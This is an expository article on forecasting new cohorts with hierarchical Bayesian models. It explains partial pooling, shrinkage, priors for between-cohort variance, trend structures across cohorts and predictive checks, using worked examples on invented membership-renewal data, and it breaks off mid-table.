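# Forecasting new cohorts from older ones with hierarchical Bayesian models

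## Cohorts with little data and the idea of partial pooling

A cohort is a group of people or items that enter observation in the same period and are followed from then on, such as the women born in one year, the donors a charity recruits in one year, or the accidents that fall in one insurance year. Forecasters usually care most about the newest cohorts but have the least data on them. Hierarchical Bayesian models suit this situation because they treat cohorts as different but related. They use the older cohorts to estimate how much cohorts tend to differ. That estimate determines how much weight the forecast for a new cohort gives to that cohort's few observations and how much to the data from older cohorts.

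The table below uses invented figures to show the typical shape of cohort data. It follows the people who joined a society in each year from 2021 to 2025 and gives the percentage still paying after each annual renewal date, as of the end of 2026.

| Year joined | 1st renewal | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 63 | 50 | 43 | 39 | 36 |
| 2022 | 57 | 45 | 38 | 35 | |
| 2023 | 64 | 52 | 45 | | |
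| 2024 | 56 | 44 | | | |
| 2025 | 40 | | | | |

The oldest cohort's row is full, each later row is one cell shorter, and the newest has a single cell. Guttel, Moradov and colleagues (2025) describe the same layout for revenue from app subscribers in *Enhancing Forecasting with a 2D Time Series Approach for Cohort-Based Data*. An empty cell's distance from the diagonal between known and unknown cells is the length of the forecast needed to fill it. The newest cohort therefore has the shortest record and needs the longest forecast. Guttel and colleagues fill the table one column at a time, feeding each forecast into the next column, and acknowledge that this makes uncertainty hard to estimate. A Bayesian model instead fills each empty cell with a probability distribution.

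The first column is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose each of the four older cohorts had several thousand members, but only 25 people joined in 2025, and 10 of them renewed. We want to estimate the 2025 cohort's underlying renewal rate, which is the rate we would see if a great many people of the same kind had joined.

### Complete, no and partial pooling

Complete pooling treats all cohorts as identical and combines their data, which gives an estimate of about 60% because 25 people hardly change an average over thousands. No pooling estimates each cohort from its own data alone, which gives 40%. Orduz (2025), in *Cohort Revenue & Retention Analysis*, explains that when a business tracks its customers, complete pooling can hide patterns specific to a cohort, while no pooling leaves too little data for new cohorts. Orduz also points out that a retention rate of 0.4 may mean 4 customers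 out of 10 or 400,000 out of a million, and the estimate from 10 customers is far less certain.

A less obvious fault of no pooling is that it makes small groups look extreme. Gelman and Hill, in *Multilevel linear models*, illustrate this with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses across 85 Minnesota counties. Lac Qui Parle had the highest average, but only two of its houses were measured. It may well be a high-radon county, but two houses are too few to justify ranking it first. Averages over few observations vary widely by chance, so the smallest groups, such as a new cohort with a handful of members, tend to end up at the top or bottom of a list of separate estimates.

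Partial pooling estimates each cohort from a mix of its own data and the other cohorts' data, with weights set by the model. The choice between complete, partial and no pooling can matter a good deal. In *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset*, Potter, Everett and colleagues (2025) compared the three on records of aggressive episodes among 70 young psychiatric inpatients with autism, estimating the average number of further episodes that one episode directly triggers. Complete pooling gave 0.90, but a single patient accounted for about a quarter of all episodes and strongly influenced the result. No pooling gave 0.72 ± 0.14, and 17 of the 70 patients had no recorded episodes, so nothing could be estimated from their own data. Partial pooling gave 0.74 ± 0.03. Because each triggered episode can trigger others, the expected total number of episodes descending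 from a single one is about three times as high at 0.90 as at 0.74.

### The two-level model and the shrinkage weight

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the data come in. Combining the prior with the data produces the posterior, the updated distribution for that quantity. In a hierarchical model, each cohort's parameters come from a common distribution, which the analyst estimates from all the cohorts together. The older cohorts therefore largely determine the prior for a new one.

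The simplest version has two levels. Write θⱼ for the true mean of cohort j, ȳⱼ for the average that its nⱼ members actually show, and N(a, b) for a normal distribution with mean a and variance b:

θⱼ ~ N(μ, τ²)

ȳⱼ ~ N(θⱼ, vⱼ), where vⱼ = σ² / nⱼ

Here μ is the mean across cohorts and τ (tau) is the between-cohort standard deviation, which measures how much the true means differ. Within a cohort, single observations have standard deviation σ, and the cohort's average has sampling variance v, which shrinks as the cohort grows. A full Bayesian treatment adds priors for μ, τ and σ.

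If those three quantities are known, the posterior mean for a cohort is a weighted average:

estimate = w × ȳⱼ + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + vⱼ)

The weight w comes from counting each source of information in proportion to the inverse of its variance. The cohort's own average has variance v and the common distribution has variance τ², so the share given to the cohort's own data is (1/v) / (1/v + 1/τ²), which simplifies to w. Lindley and Smith (1972) gave the estimate in this form in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, an early statement of the method, and noted that the most extreme values move furthest towards the centre. This movement of a cohort's estimate away from its own data and towards the common mean is called shrinkage.

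For the society, μ is 60%. The first renewal rates of the older cohorts (63, 57, 64 and 56) have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Each cohort has thousands of members, so almost none of that spread is sampling noise, and τ is about 4. Each member either renews or doesn't, so σ is about 50 points. For 25 members, v is 2,500 / 25 = 100, and w is 16 / 116, or about 0.14. The estimate for the 2025 cohort is 0.14 × 40 + 0.86 × 60, or about 57%. If 400 people had joined and the same 40% had renewed, v would be 6.25, w about 0.72 and the estimate about 46%.

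The formula estimates a renewal rate of 57% for the 2025 cohort, although only 10 of its 25 members renewed, because it weighs two improbabilities against each other. If the true rate were 60%, ten or fewer renewals would occur only about 3% of the time. But a true rate of 40% would be five between-cohort standard deviations below the mean, and none of the four earlier cohorts was much more than one standard deviation from it. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that the 2025 cohort comes from the same distribution as the others.

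With no observations, w is 0 and the estimate is the common mean; as n grows, w approaches 1. When τ is zero, the cohorts are identical and partial pooling becomes complete pooling. When τ is very large, it becomes no pooling. Gelman and Hill describe the common distribution as a "soft constraint" on the group means, in contrast to the hard constraint of complete pooling. They interpret the ratio σ²/τ² as the number of observations to which the common distribution is equivalent. In the radon data, after adjusting for the floor where each measurement was taken, that number was about five houses, so the estimate for a county with fewer than five measurements depended more on the other counties' data than on its own. For the society, the ratio is 2,500 / 16, or about 156 members.

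### Exchangeability

The common distribution rests on a judgement that the cohorts are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, we have no reason to expect one cohort to differ from another in a known direction. Formally, the joint distribution of the parameters stays the same however their labels are shuffled. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) applies this definition to sets of medical studies. *Am I Allowed a Hierarchy?* (Saunders, 2026) gives the example of drawing three marbles, without replacement, from an urn of three red and two blue. The sequence red, blue, red has probability 3/5 × 2/4 × 2/3 = 1/5, and blue, red, red has probability 2/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/5. Each draw changes the odds for the next, so the draws are not independent, but their order does not affect the probability of the sequence. By a theorem of Bruno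 de Finetti, any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from one distribution with unknown parameters, which is what a hierarchical model describes.

Exchangeable groups can differ, and τ measures by how much. If they differ greatly, the estimate of τ is large and the model pools little. Critics have often taken the assumption to be stronger than it is. When Lindley and Smith presented their paper, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected that schools, for instance, plainly differ, and that records exist to show it. Gelman (2022), in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, replies that Kempthorne had confused "exchangeable" with "identical". Analysts can account for known differences by adding predictors. If the 2025 members had joined at a discount, the analyst could include the discount and assume exchangeability only for the remaining variation.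 Exchangeability also does not require the cohorts to be a random sample from a larger population, which Higgins and colleagues count as an advantage of the Bayesian interpretation.

Still, Lindley and Smith insisted that the assumption of exchangeability be realistic in each application. In a field trial that mixes standard crop varieties with experimental ones, they would assume exchangeability within each set but not across both. Cohorts raise a further difficulty because they arrive in order. If the society's four older renewal rates had come in the order 64, 63, 57 and 56, most people would see a decline and expect less than 56 next. The exchangeable model ignores order, so it would give the same forecast as before, centred on 60. Orduz's customer model avoids this by using each cohort's position in time as a numerical input, on the assumption that neighbouring cohorts behave more alike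 than distant ones. Drift and sudden breaks across cohorts are among the main reasons borrowing from older ones goes wrong.

### Forecasting a cohort with no data

Suppose now that the 2026 members have joined and none has yet reached a renewal date. With n at zero, w is zero as well, and the distribution for the cohort's true rate centres on μ. Its variance has two parts. The new cohort will depart from μ by an unknown amount with variance τ². And μ itself is uncertain, because the evidence for it is a limited number of older cohorts: if J of them are well observed, the average of their means has variance τ²/J around μ. With τ known, the total is

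τ² + τ²/J = τ² (1 + 1/J)

This is a special case of the formula in *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, which adds τ² to the squared standard error of μ. For the society, J is 4 without the 25 members of 2025, so the variance is 20 and the standard deviation is about 4.5 points. With a hundred older cohorts, the standard deviation would still be about 4 points, because more cohorts improve the estimate of the average but don't reduce how much the next cohort may differ from it.

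A conclusion can depend on whether the interval is for the mean effect or for the true effect in a new study. Higgins and colleagues pooled 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks, compared with healthy people. The 95% interval for the mean deficit ran from 0.18 to 0.55 standard deviations, clearly above zero. The 95% interval for the true deficit in a new study ran from −0.12 to 0.84, which includes zero.

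These intervals concern underlying rates and effects, whereas a forecaster often needs a distribution for the observations themselves, such as how many of the 2026 members will renew. That is the posterior predictive distribution: the model's probability distribution for data not yet seen, given the data used to fit it. Simulation is the usual way to obtain it. Software for Bayesian models returns thousands of draws from the posterior, each a plausible combination of μ, τ and σ. For every draw, the analyst

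1. simulates a true mean for the new cohort from N(μ, τ²), using that draw's μ and τ;
2. simulates the observations of the cohort's members around that mean.

The simulated observations form the forecast, and dropping the lowest 10% and highest 10% gives an 80% interval. For a cohort that already has data, posterior draws of that cohort's mean replace step 1. Renewals are yes-or-no outcomes, which a normal distribution only approximates. A tutorial for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, covers two alternatives. One uses a beta distribution (a flexible distribution between 0 and 1) for the groups' chances of success, and the other uses a normal distribution for their log odds.

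The textbook Bayes Rules!, in *Chapter 16 (Normal) Hierarchical Models without Predictors*, works through the procedure using Spotify popularity scores, from 0 to 100, for 350 songs by 44 artists. The 80% prediction interval is 51 to 88 for the next song by Frank Ocean, who had 40 songs in the data, and 26 to 79 for a song by an artist with none. Both intervals allow for variation from song to song and for uncertainty about the parameters. The second is wider because it also allows for variation between artists.

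If 25 people joined the society in 2026, chance variation among them adds a variance of 100 to the 20 for the cohort's true rate, and the 80% interval for the share who renew is roughly 46% to 74%. With 400 members, the interval is about 53% to 67%. Adding more members narrows the interval only slightly more, since even an enormous cohort would have an interval of 54% to 66%.

All the society's intervals treat τ as known, but four cohorts give little information about a standard deviation. As an approximate correction for non-Bayesian analyses, Higgins and colleagues suggest replacing the normal distribution with a t-distribution on J − 2 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails. This widens the 95% interval for the 2026 cohort's true rate from 51–69% to 41–79%. In a Bayesian simulation, τ varies from draw to draw, so the forecast includes this uncertainty without a separate correction.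 However, when there are few groups, the forecast depends partly on the prior for τ. In the task-switching example, using a different, supposedly uninformative prior for τ² changed the interval for a new study from (−0.12, 0.84) to (−0.01, 0.73).

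## When borrowing reduces error and when it adds error

Partial pooling pulls a cohort's estimated average towards the common mean. This reduces the error from chance variation in a small sample, but it biases the estimate if the cohort truly differs from the others. Whether pooling reduces the overall error depends on how far the cohort's true mean lies from the common mean.

### The break-even distance

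Call that distance δ, so that θ = μ + δ, and treat μ, τ and v as known. The pooled estimate, w × ȳ + (1 − w) × μ, misses θ by

w(ȳ − θ) − (1 − w)δ

The sampling noise, w(ȳ − θ), averages zero and has variance w²v. The bias, (1 − w)δ, is the same however the sample turns out. The expected squared error is therefore

w²v + (1 − w)²δ²

The cohort's own average has an expected squared error of v. Partial pooling wins when (1 − w)²δ² is less than (1 − w²)v, or equivalently when δ² < v(1 + w)/(1 − w). The economists Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, derive this condition for any fixed weight. With the model's own weight, w = τ²/(τ² + v), it becomes

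δ² < 2τ² + v

For the 25 members who joined the society in 2025, v is 100 and τ² is 16, so the limit for δ² is 132 and the break-even distance is about 11.5 points. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points for that cohort and for a cohort of 400.

| True distance from common mean | Own average, 25 members | Partial pooling, 25 members | Own average, 400 members | Partial pooling, 400 members |
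|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 10 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 11.5 | 10 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 18 | 10 | 15.6 | 2.5 | 5.4 |

If the distance were 18 points, the true renewal rate would be 42%, which is quite compatible with 10 renewals among 25 people. The pooled estimate would then have a typical error of 15.6 points, against 10 for the raw average. Worse, the posterior standard deviation would still be about 3.7 points, because its formula, √(wv), depends only on τ and v, not on how surprising the cohort's data are. A 95% interval would extend about 7 points either side of an estimate near 57% and would almost never include 42%.

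The figure of 3.7 is correct as an average over many cohorts. If δ varies from cohort to cohort with variance τ², the average squared error is w²v + (1 − w)²τ², which equals wv. Fairall and Glinnan prove that no other weight gives a smaller average. Under that distribution, only about one cohort in 250 lies more than 11.5 points from the mean, but the newest cohort may come from a different distribution. A larger sample reduces the error this causes because it raises w. For very large cohorts, the break-even distance is only 1.4τ. About 16% of cohorts lie beyond it even when the model is right, but the model shrinks their estimates so little that borrowing adds almost no error.

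### Estimating τ from a few cohorts

The break-even calculation assumes τ is known, but τ is the hardest part of the model to estimate. The four older cohorts' renewal rates have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Even if those rates were exact, the usual 95% confidence interval for τ would run from 2.3 to 15 points. Ten cohorts with the same spread would narrow it to between 2.8 and 7.5. Recruiting more members into each cohort would not help, because the number of groups, not the amount of data in each, identifies τ (Bindoff, 2026, *A Flat Connection*).

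With small cohorts, the analyst must also separate real differences from sampling noise. Suppose a society had five cohorts of 25 members each, and τ was 4. The expected variance of the cohorts' averages would be 116, of which 100 is noise. A common estimate of τ² subtracts the noise from the observed variance and replaces any negative result with zero. In about half of such data sets, the observed variance would fall below 100 by chance, so the estimate of τ would be zero even though the cohorts differ. With ten cohorts of that size, this would happen about 44% of the time.

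An estimate of zero makes w zero for every cohort, which is complete pooling. For a cohort of 25, the average error of the point estimate rises only slightly, from 3.7 to 4 points. For a cohort of 400, it rises from 2.1 to 4, well above the 2.5 points of the cohort's own average. The effect on uncertainty is worse in both cases, because the forecast does not allow for a new cohort being different.

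In *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013) propose a penalty for analysts who want a single estimate of τ, to keep that estimate above zero. When the ordinary estimate would be zero, the penalized estimate is about one standard error above zero, which is still consistent with the data. The penalty has less effect as the number of groups grows.

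A fully Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of τ, so its estimate of τ does not collapse to zero, but it needs a prior. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows why some priors that look neutral are not. The data can never entirely rule out a τ of zero, because the likelihood stays above zero as τ approaches zero, however much the groups differ. A prior that is flat on the logarithm of τ puts infinite weight near zero, so it gives no valid posterior. The inverse-gamma prior with tiny parameters, long a default in Bayesian software, approximates that flat prior, and its results depend on how tiny the parameters are.

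Gelman demonstrates the problem with experiments in eight schools on coaching for the SAT, a US college admission test. With a uniform prior on τ, the posterior was spread mostly over values below 20 points. An inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to 1 confined τ largely to between 0.5 and 5 points. The likelihood is nearly flat in that range, so the prior determined most of the result. The uniform prior worked poorly when the analysis used only three of the schools, because the posterior had a long tail of implausibly large values, which would lead to too little shrinkage. A half-Cauchy prior, which peaks at zero and declines slowly, removed most of that tail. Gelman therefore recommended starting with the uniform prior, and using the half-Cauchy or a related prior when there are fewer than about five groups.

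The society's four older cohorts fall in that range, and with so few cohorts, the choice of prior alone can double the width of a forecast. If we treat the cohorts' rates as exact, a uniform prior gives τ a posterior median of 6 points and a 90% interval from 2.9 to 22. A half-normal prior (the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero) with a scale of 5 points gives a median of 4.5 and an interval from 2.6 to 8.4. The 95% interval for the true renewal rate of a new cohort without data is 36% to 84% under the uniform prior and about 48% to 72% under the half-normal.

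Later advice has moved towards more informative priors. By 2018 Gelman favoured half-normal priors (blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, 2018). *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) warns that a handful of subgroups is typically too few to inform τ, and translates the scale of a half-normal prior into differences between groups. With a scale of 5 points, a cohort's distance from the common mean has a prior median of about 1.9 points and a 5% chance of exceeding 10.9. Two cohorts have a 5% chance of differing by more than about 15 points. The society's staff can judge whether such differences are reasonable far more easily than they can judge τ. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) recommends asking experts how far apart two comparable studies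 could be at most, or building the prior from the variation found in earlier analyses.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about the shape of the prior. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) uses a half-normal because its design has at least 100 sites, and describes the half-Cauchy as a common alternative when the data carry little information about τ. The half-Cauchy has a heavier tail, however, and others want a tighter prior in that situation. Some also defend the inverse-gamma family when its parameters encode real knowledge. In simulations, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found that inverse-gamma priors usually gave more biased estimates of the standard deviation than half-t priors (the family that includes the half-Cauchy), but similar coverage with shorter intervals.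 *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) suggests centring the inverse-gamma prior on a value from earlier research, and advises analysts to check routinely whether their conclusions change under a different prior.

How much a wrong value of τ matters depends on the forecast. In *Pinning the group-level variance parameters to speed computation for hierarchical models* (2026), Gelman often recommends fixing the group-level variance at a value chosen from knowledge of the subject, since estimates are often not very sensitive to it within a sensible range. The same holds for the society's 25 members of 2025, where assuming a τ of 8 when the truth is 4 raises the average error only from 3.7 to 4.6 points. But for a cohort with no data, nearly all the width of the interval for its true rate comes from τ, so doubling τ roughly doubles the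 interval.

### Cohorts that arrive in order

When the society's older renewal rates are in declining order (64, 63, 57 and 56), the exchangeable model still centres its forecast for every future cohort on 60. The uncertainty is the same whether the cohort joins next year or in five years.

A random walk instead assumes that each cohort's true mean equals the previous cohort's plus a random step with standard deviation s. The forecast for the next cohort is centred on the latest cohort's mean, 56, and the variance k cohorts ahead is ks². The forecast continues the decline only if the analyst adds a drift, which is a fixed amount added to every step. A common variant applies the random walk to the slope, the change from one cohort to the next, rather than to the level. *Smoothing for age-period-cohort models* (2023) describes this variant as standard in Bayesian work on such data. The variant's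 forecasts extend the latest slope, and their variance grows much faster. Five cohorts ahead, it is 55 times the variance one cohort ahead, compared with five times for the ordinary random walk.

An autoregressive model lies between the exchangeable model and the random walk. Each cohort keeps a fraction λ of the previous cohort's departure from the long-run mean, and a random step is added. The centre k cohorts ahead is

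μ + λᵏ(θ_latest − μ)

and the variance is s²(1 − λ²ᵏ)/(1 − λ²), which levels off instead of growing without limit. Setting λ to 0 gives the exchangeable model, and as λ approaches 1 the model becomes a random walk.

A changepoint model assumes that cohorts share one distribution up to some point in the sequence and another after it. If a break came after the second cohort, the forecast centres on the two cohorts since then, at 56.5. Most of the probability lies close to that level, but a small part is spread widely to allow for another break, and that part grows with each cohort further ahead.

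The next table compares the four models for the declining sequence. It shows the centre and standard deviation of a future cohort's true rate, with all parameters treated as known. The random walk has steps of 3.6 points, the typical size of the three observed changes. The autoregressive model has a λ of 0.7 and a long-run standard deviation of 4. In the changepoint model, cohorts vary by 2 points around the current level, and each new cohort has a 10% chance of starting a new regime, in which rates centre on 60 with a standard deviation of 10.

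| Structure | Next cohort | Three ahead | Five ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable | 60.0 ± 4.0 | 60.0 ± 4.0 | 60.0 ± 4.0 |
| Autoregressive | 57.2 ± 2.9 | 58.6 ± 3.8 | 59.3 ± 3.9 |
| Random walk | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 56.0 ± 6.2 | 56.0 ± 8.0 |
| Changepoint | 56.9 ± 3.8 | 57.4 ± 5.7 | 57.9 ± 6.8 |

Four cohorts are too few to show which structure is right, but longer series can show it. Fung, Peters and Shevchenko (2017), in *Cohort effects in mortality modelling*, fitted an autoregressive cohort effect to death rates at ages 65 to 95 in England and Wales, the United States and Italy. For men in England and Wales, the autoregressive coefficient λ was 0.993, with a 95% interval from 0.977 to 0.999, so 93% of a cohort's departure from the long-run mean would remain ten birth years later. For American women, λ was 0.89, so only 31% would remain.

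The estimated cohort effects for England and Wales and for Italy also had a sharp kink around the generation born in 1920. A random walk fits such breaks poorly when data are sparse, because its prior penalises the squares of the steps. A single jump of 6 points incurs six times the penalty of the same change spread evenly over six cohorts, so the model tends to turn a sudden break into a gradual slope. A changepoint model can represent the break directly, but there must be enough data to detect it. With the society's original figures and a 10% prior chance that the 2025 cohort started a new regime, 10 renewals among 25 members raise that chance only to about 15%. The same 40% renewal rate among 400 members raises it to about 98%. An analyst can also estimate the position of the break from the data, as in a model of charity donors discussed below, or use a prior that discounts older data,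 as some clinical trials do.

The model's structure also shapes long-range forecasts, and its effects are easy to mistake for findings. The last birth year in the mortality data was 1945, and the forecasts of Fung and colleagues change trend at that cohort. For example, the forecast death rate for people aged 75 bends in 2020, when people born in 1945 reach that age. Up to that year, the forecast uses cohort effects estimated from data, and from then on it uses the autoregressive model's projections.

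### Forecasting the rest of a curve

Forecasting a cohort usually means forecasting a whole curve. For the society, that includes both the first renewal rate (the cohort's level, a) and how far the rate falls by the fourth renewal (b). A hierarchical model treats each cohort's pair (a, b) as a draw from a joint distribution with means μₐ and μᵦ, standard deviations τₐ and τᵦ, and correlation ρ.

A cohort with one renewal date behind it has data on a but none on b. Its fall therefore comes from the older cohorts, by way of the average fall and the correlation. If the two quantities are jointly normal and ȳ is the observed first renewal rate, the expected fall is the conditional mean

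E(b | ȳ) = μᵦ + ρ (τᵦ/τₐ) w (ȳ − μₐ)

where w is the shrinkage weight for the level. The remaining variance is τᵦ²(1 − ρ²w). With several early observations and several later ones, the same rule holds in matrix form: the expected later values are their means, plus the covariance between later and early values, times the inverse of the early observations' covariance matrix (noise included), times the early observations' departures from their means. Fung and colleagues use an update of this form each time a new year of death rates comes in.

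Suppose renewal rates in older cohorts fall by an average of 23 points between the first and fourth renewals. The fall has a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.5 with the cohort's starting level, so cohorts that start higher tend to fall further. In a new cohort of 400 members, 50% renew the first time. Shrinkage puts the cohort's level at 52.8%, about 7 points below the mean, and the formula lowers the expected fall to 20.3 points. The forecast for the fourth renewal is 32.5%, compared with 29.8% without the correlation.

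The early data reduce the standard deviation of the fall only from 3 to 2.7 points, and even a correlation of 0.9 would leave it at 1.9. If ρ is zero, the first renewal provides no information about the fall, and the later part of the curve is the shared shape moved up or down. A model can therefore fit a new cohort's early data closely and still forecast its later course badly.

The correlation is also hard to estimate because only cohorts old enough to show both quantities contribute to it. In the society's table, only two cohorts have reached a fourth renewal, and two points always lie on a straight line, which gives a perfect correlation whatever the true value. If the analyst took a correlation of 1 at face value, the forecast would be far too certain. A prior can guard against this. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness* uses the LKJ(2) prior, whose density for a single correlation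 is proportional to 1 − ρ², so values near −1 and 1 are unlikely.

### Age, calendar time and cohort

Differences between cohorts can also come from something other than the cohorts themselves. If renewal rates fall from one joining year to the next, the newer members may be less committed, or the society may have become less attractive to everybody in recent years. Statisticians distinguish age effects (here, years since joining), period effects, which apply to everyone in a calendar year, and cohort effects. The trouble is that the three are tied together by arithmetic:

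period = cohort + age

Because cohort = period − age, a linear trend in any one of the three can always be rewritten as trends in the other two. Suppose that at every renewal, each cohort renews at a rate 2 points below the cohort that joined a year earlier. The results would be exactly the same if renewal rates instead fell by 2 points each calendar year and the decline with years since joining were 2 points a year smaller. No amount of such data can distinguish the two descriptions. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) gives an example from American voting in which three trends cancel out: everybody becomes 1% more Democratic each year, people become 1% more Republican with each year of age, and each birth cohort is 1% more Republican than the one before.

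The data identify departures from straight lines, leaving only the division of the linear trend undetermined. A bad year that affects every cohort at once can be detected, and so can the kink at the 1920 birth cohort, because no combination of linear trends can reproduce either.

That division does not affect forecasts if all three trends continue, since the identity holds in the future too. It matters when the analyst extends one trend and stops another. In the society's case, suppose the analyst assumes that whatever has been changing will stay at its latest value. The past renewals are consistent with a change between cohorts or a change in calendar time, but the forecasts differ. If the change was between cohorts, existing members will follow the usual decline with years since joining. If it was in calendar time, that decline will be 2 points a year slower from now on, so the forecast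 for an existing cohort five years ahead will be 10 points higher.

A Bayesian model always produces an answer here, because its priors determine which of the equally good descriptions it favours. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) demonstrates bias from this kind of regularisation and writes out the model with a random-walk prior on each of the three effects. This prior penalises squared steps. Suppose the three step sizes have the same standard deviation, and the truth is a pure cohort trend of 1 point per year, with no age or period effect. Cohorts outnumber both ages and periods, so a cohort trend incurs a larger penalty than an age or period trend of the same size. Among the descriptions that fit the data equally well, the one with the smallest penalty keeps half the cohort trend, adds a period trend of half a point a year, and adds an age effect of minus half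 a point a year. If the forecast then holds the period effect at its last value, it shows every existing cohort declining by half a point a year as it ages, although each is actually stable.

The mortality models of Fung and colleagues show a similar sensitivity in real data. They fitted one version in which the strength of the cohort effect could vary with age and another in which it could not. For American men, the two versions gave quite different estimates of both the period and the cohort effects from the same deaths. An analyst who wants to forecast new cohorts from such a model has to use information outside the data to decide which trend to attribute to cohorts and which to calendar time.

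## Testing forecasts on data the model has not seen

Two models can fit the same cohorts equally well and still forecast new ones very differently. Analysts therefore test a model by comparing its predictions with real data. The test is more informative if the model was not fitted to those data and if the test resembles the forecast the analyst needs to make.

### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares real data with data simulated from the fitted model. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, describe the simulated data as what would appear if the experiment that produced today's data were repeated tomorrow with the same unknown parameter values. The analyst

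1. draws a set of parameter values from the posterior;
2. uses them to simulate a data set with the same size and layout as the real one;
3. calculates a chosen statistic, such as the standard deviation, for the simulated data;
4. repeats this many times and sees where the real data's statistic falls among the simulated ones.

The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the real one. A p-value near 0 or 1 means the model rarely produces data like the real data in that respect.

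Whether a predictive check detects a model's fault depends on the statistic used. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks* gives an example with counts drawn from a distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. The fitted model is a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean, so its standard deviation is about 2.2. The model passes the check on the mean, with a p-value of 0.49, because its single parameter adjusts to match the mean. It fails on the standard deviation because none of the simulated data sets varies as much as the observed data, which shows that the model underestimates the spread. For cohorts, useful statistics include the spread between cohorts and the change from older cohorts to newer ones.

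These checks are easy to pass because they use the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) gives an extreme example, in which the model is a normal distribution with known variance and the test statistic is the average. The posterior centres close to the observed average, so the simulated averages do too, and the p-value approaches 0.5 as the sample grows. This happens even when the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Using the maximum as the statistic would have exposed the error, but an analyst can't always tell in advance which statistics the fitting process has matched.

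The ordinary check can miss overfitting, where a model fits the noise in its data, in the same way. Moran and colleagues fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to 50 observations and weakened the prior until the model overfitted badly. The ordinary check's p-value stayed near 0.5 throughout. They propose a holdout predictive check, which fits the model to one part of the data and calculates the statistic on the other. This check rejected the overfitted versions. Its p-values are also calibrated in large samples under standard conditions, so a correct model produces a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of cases. However, splitting the data leaves less for both fitting and testing, so the check may miss some faults.

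Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, sees no calibration problem for the ordinary posterior predictive check to fix, because its p-value is the probability that replicated data would be more extreme than the observed data. Gelman also prefers graphs to p-values for checking models. The disagreement is largely about what the check is for. An analyst can look for features that a model fails to reproduce without a known error rate, but a forecaster needs one to judge how often future outcomes will fall inside the model's intervals, and data already used in the fit can't provide it.

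### Simulating an existing cohort or a new one

With a hierarchical model, the analyst must also decide which parameters to keep when simulating. The analyst can keep each cohort's fitted parameters and simulate new members for that cohort, or keep only μ and τ and simulate a new cohort, as in the forecast for the society's 2026 members. Gelman and colleagues call the second option mixed predictive replication. Only the second option tests how well the model borrows information from other cohorts to forecast one without data.

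The two versions can give very different answers. If 400 people joined the society in 2025 and 40% renewed, the cohort's own posterior centres on about 46%. In about 4% of simulations from that posterior, the renewal rate is 40% or less, so the observed rate is only mildly surprising. If the analyst draws a new cohort from the common distribution instead, the probability of a rate that low is about 1 in 90,000. With 10,000 members, the p-value for the existing cohort would rise to 33%, because the posterior would match the cohort's data almost exactly.

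The same difference arises with trends. In the declining sequence 64, 63, 57 and 56, the average of the first two rates is 7 points above that of the last two. Simulations that keep each cohort's fitted rate reproduce this fall, because each cohort has thousands of members and its fitted rate is therefore close to the observed one. Simulations of four new cohorts from the exchangeable model, which ignores their order, show a fall of at least 7 points only about 4% of the time, which is some evidence that the order matters.

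*Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 2007) compared these approaches on deaths after heart surgery in children under one year old at 12 English hospitals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, 41 of 143 operations (29%) ended in death, compared with 11% at the other hospitals combined. The table gives the probability of a result at least as bad as Bristol's.

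| How the analyst simulates Bristol's deaths | p-value |
|---|---|
| From Bristol's own fitted death rate | 0.23 |
| From a new hospital, with Bristol's data included in the fit | 0.024 |
| From a new hospital, with Bristol's data left out of the fit | 0.002 |

Including Bristol in the fit makes its departure from the other hospitals harder to detect. Its data raise the estimate of its own death rate. They also increase the estimated standard deviation between hospitals from 0.19 to 0.40 on the log-odds scale, which makes an extreme hospital seem less unusual. Marshall and Spiegelhalter suggest simulating new units from the full fit as a quick screen, then refitting the model without each suspicious unit in turn. They also warn that the most extreme of many units will look surprising by chance. A simple correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of hospitals, which raises Bristol's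 from 0.002 to 0.024.

Simulating from a unit's own parameters shows whether individual observations fit the curve estimated for that unit. It can therefore test the assumed shape of a cohort's curve, but it is a weak test of how the model borrows information across cohorts.

### Four ways to hide data

Held-out data are observations that the analyst excludes from fitting and uses to test the model's forecasts. Each of the four main ways to choose them corresponds to a different forecasting task.

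| What the analyst hides | Example from the society | Task it tests |
|---|---|---|
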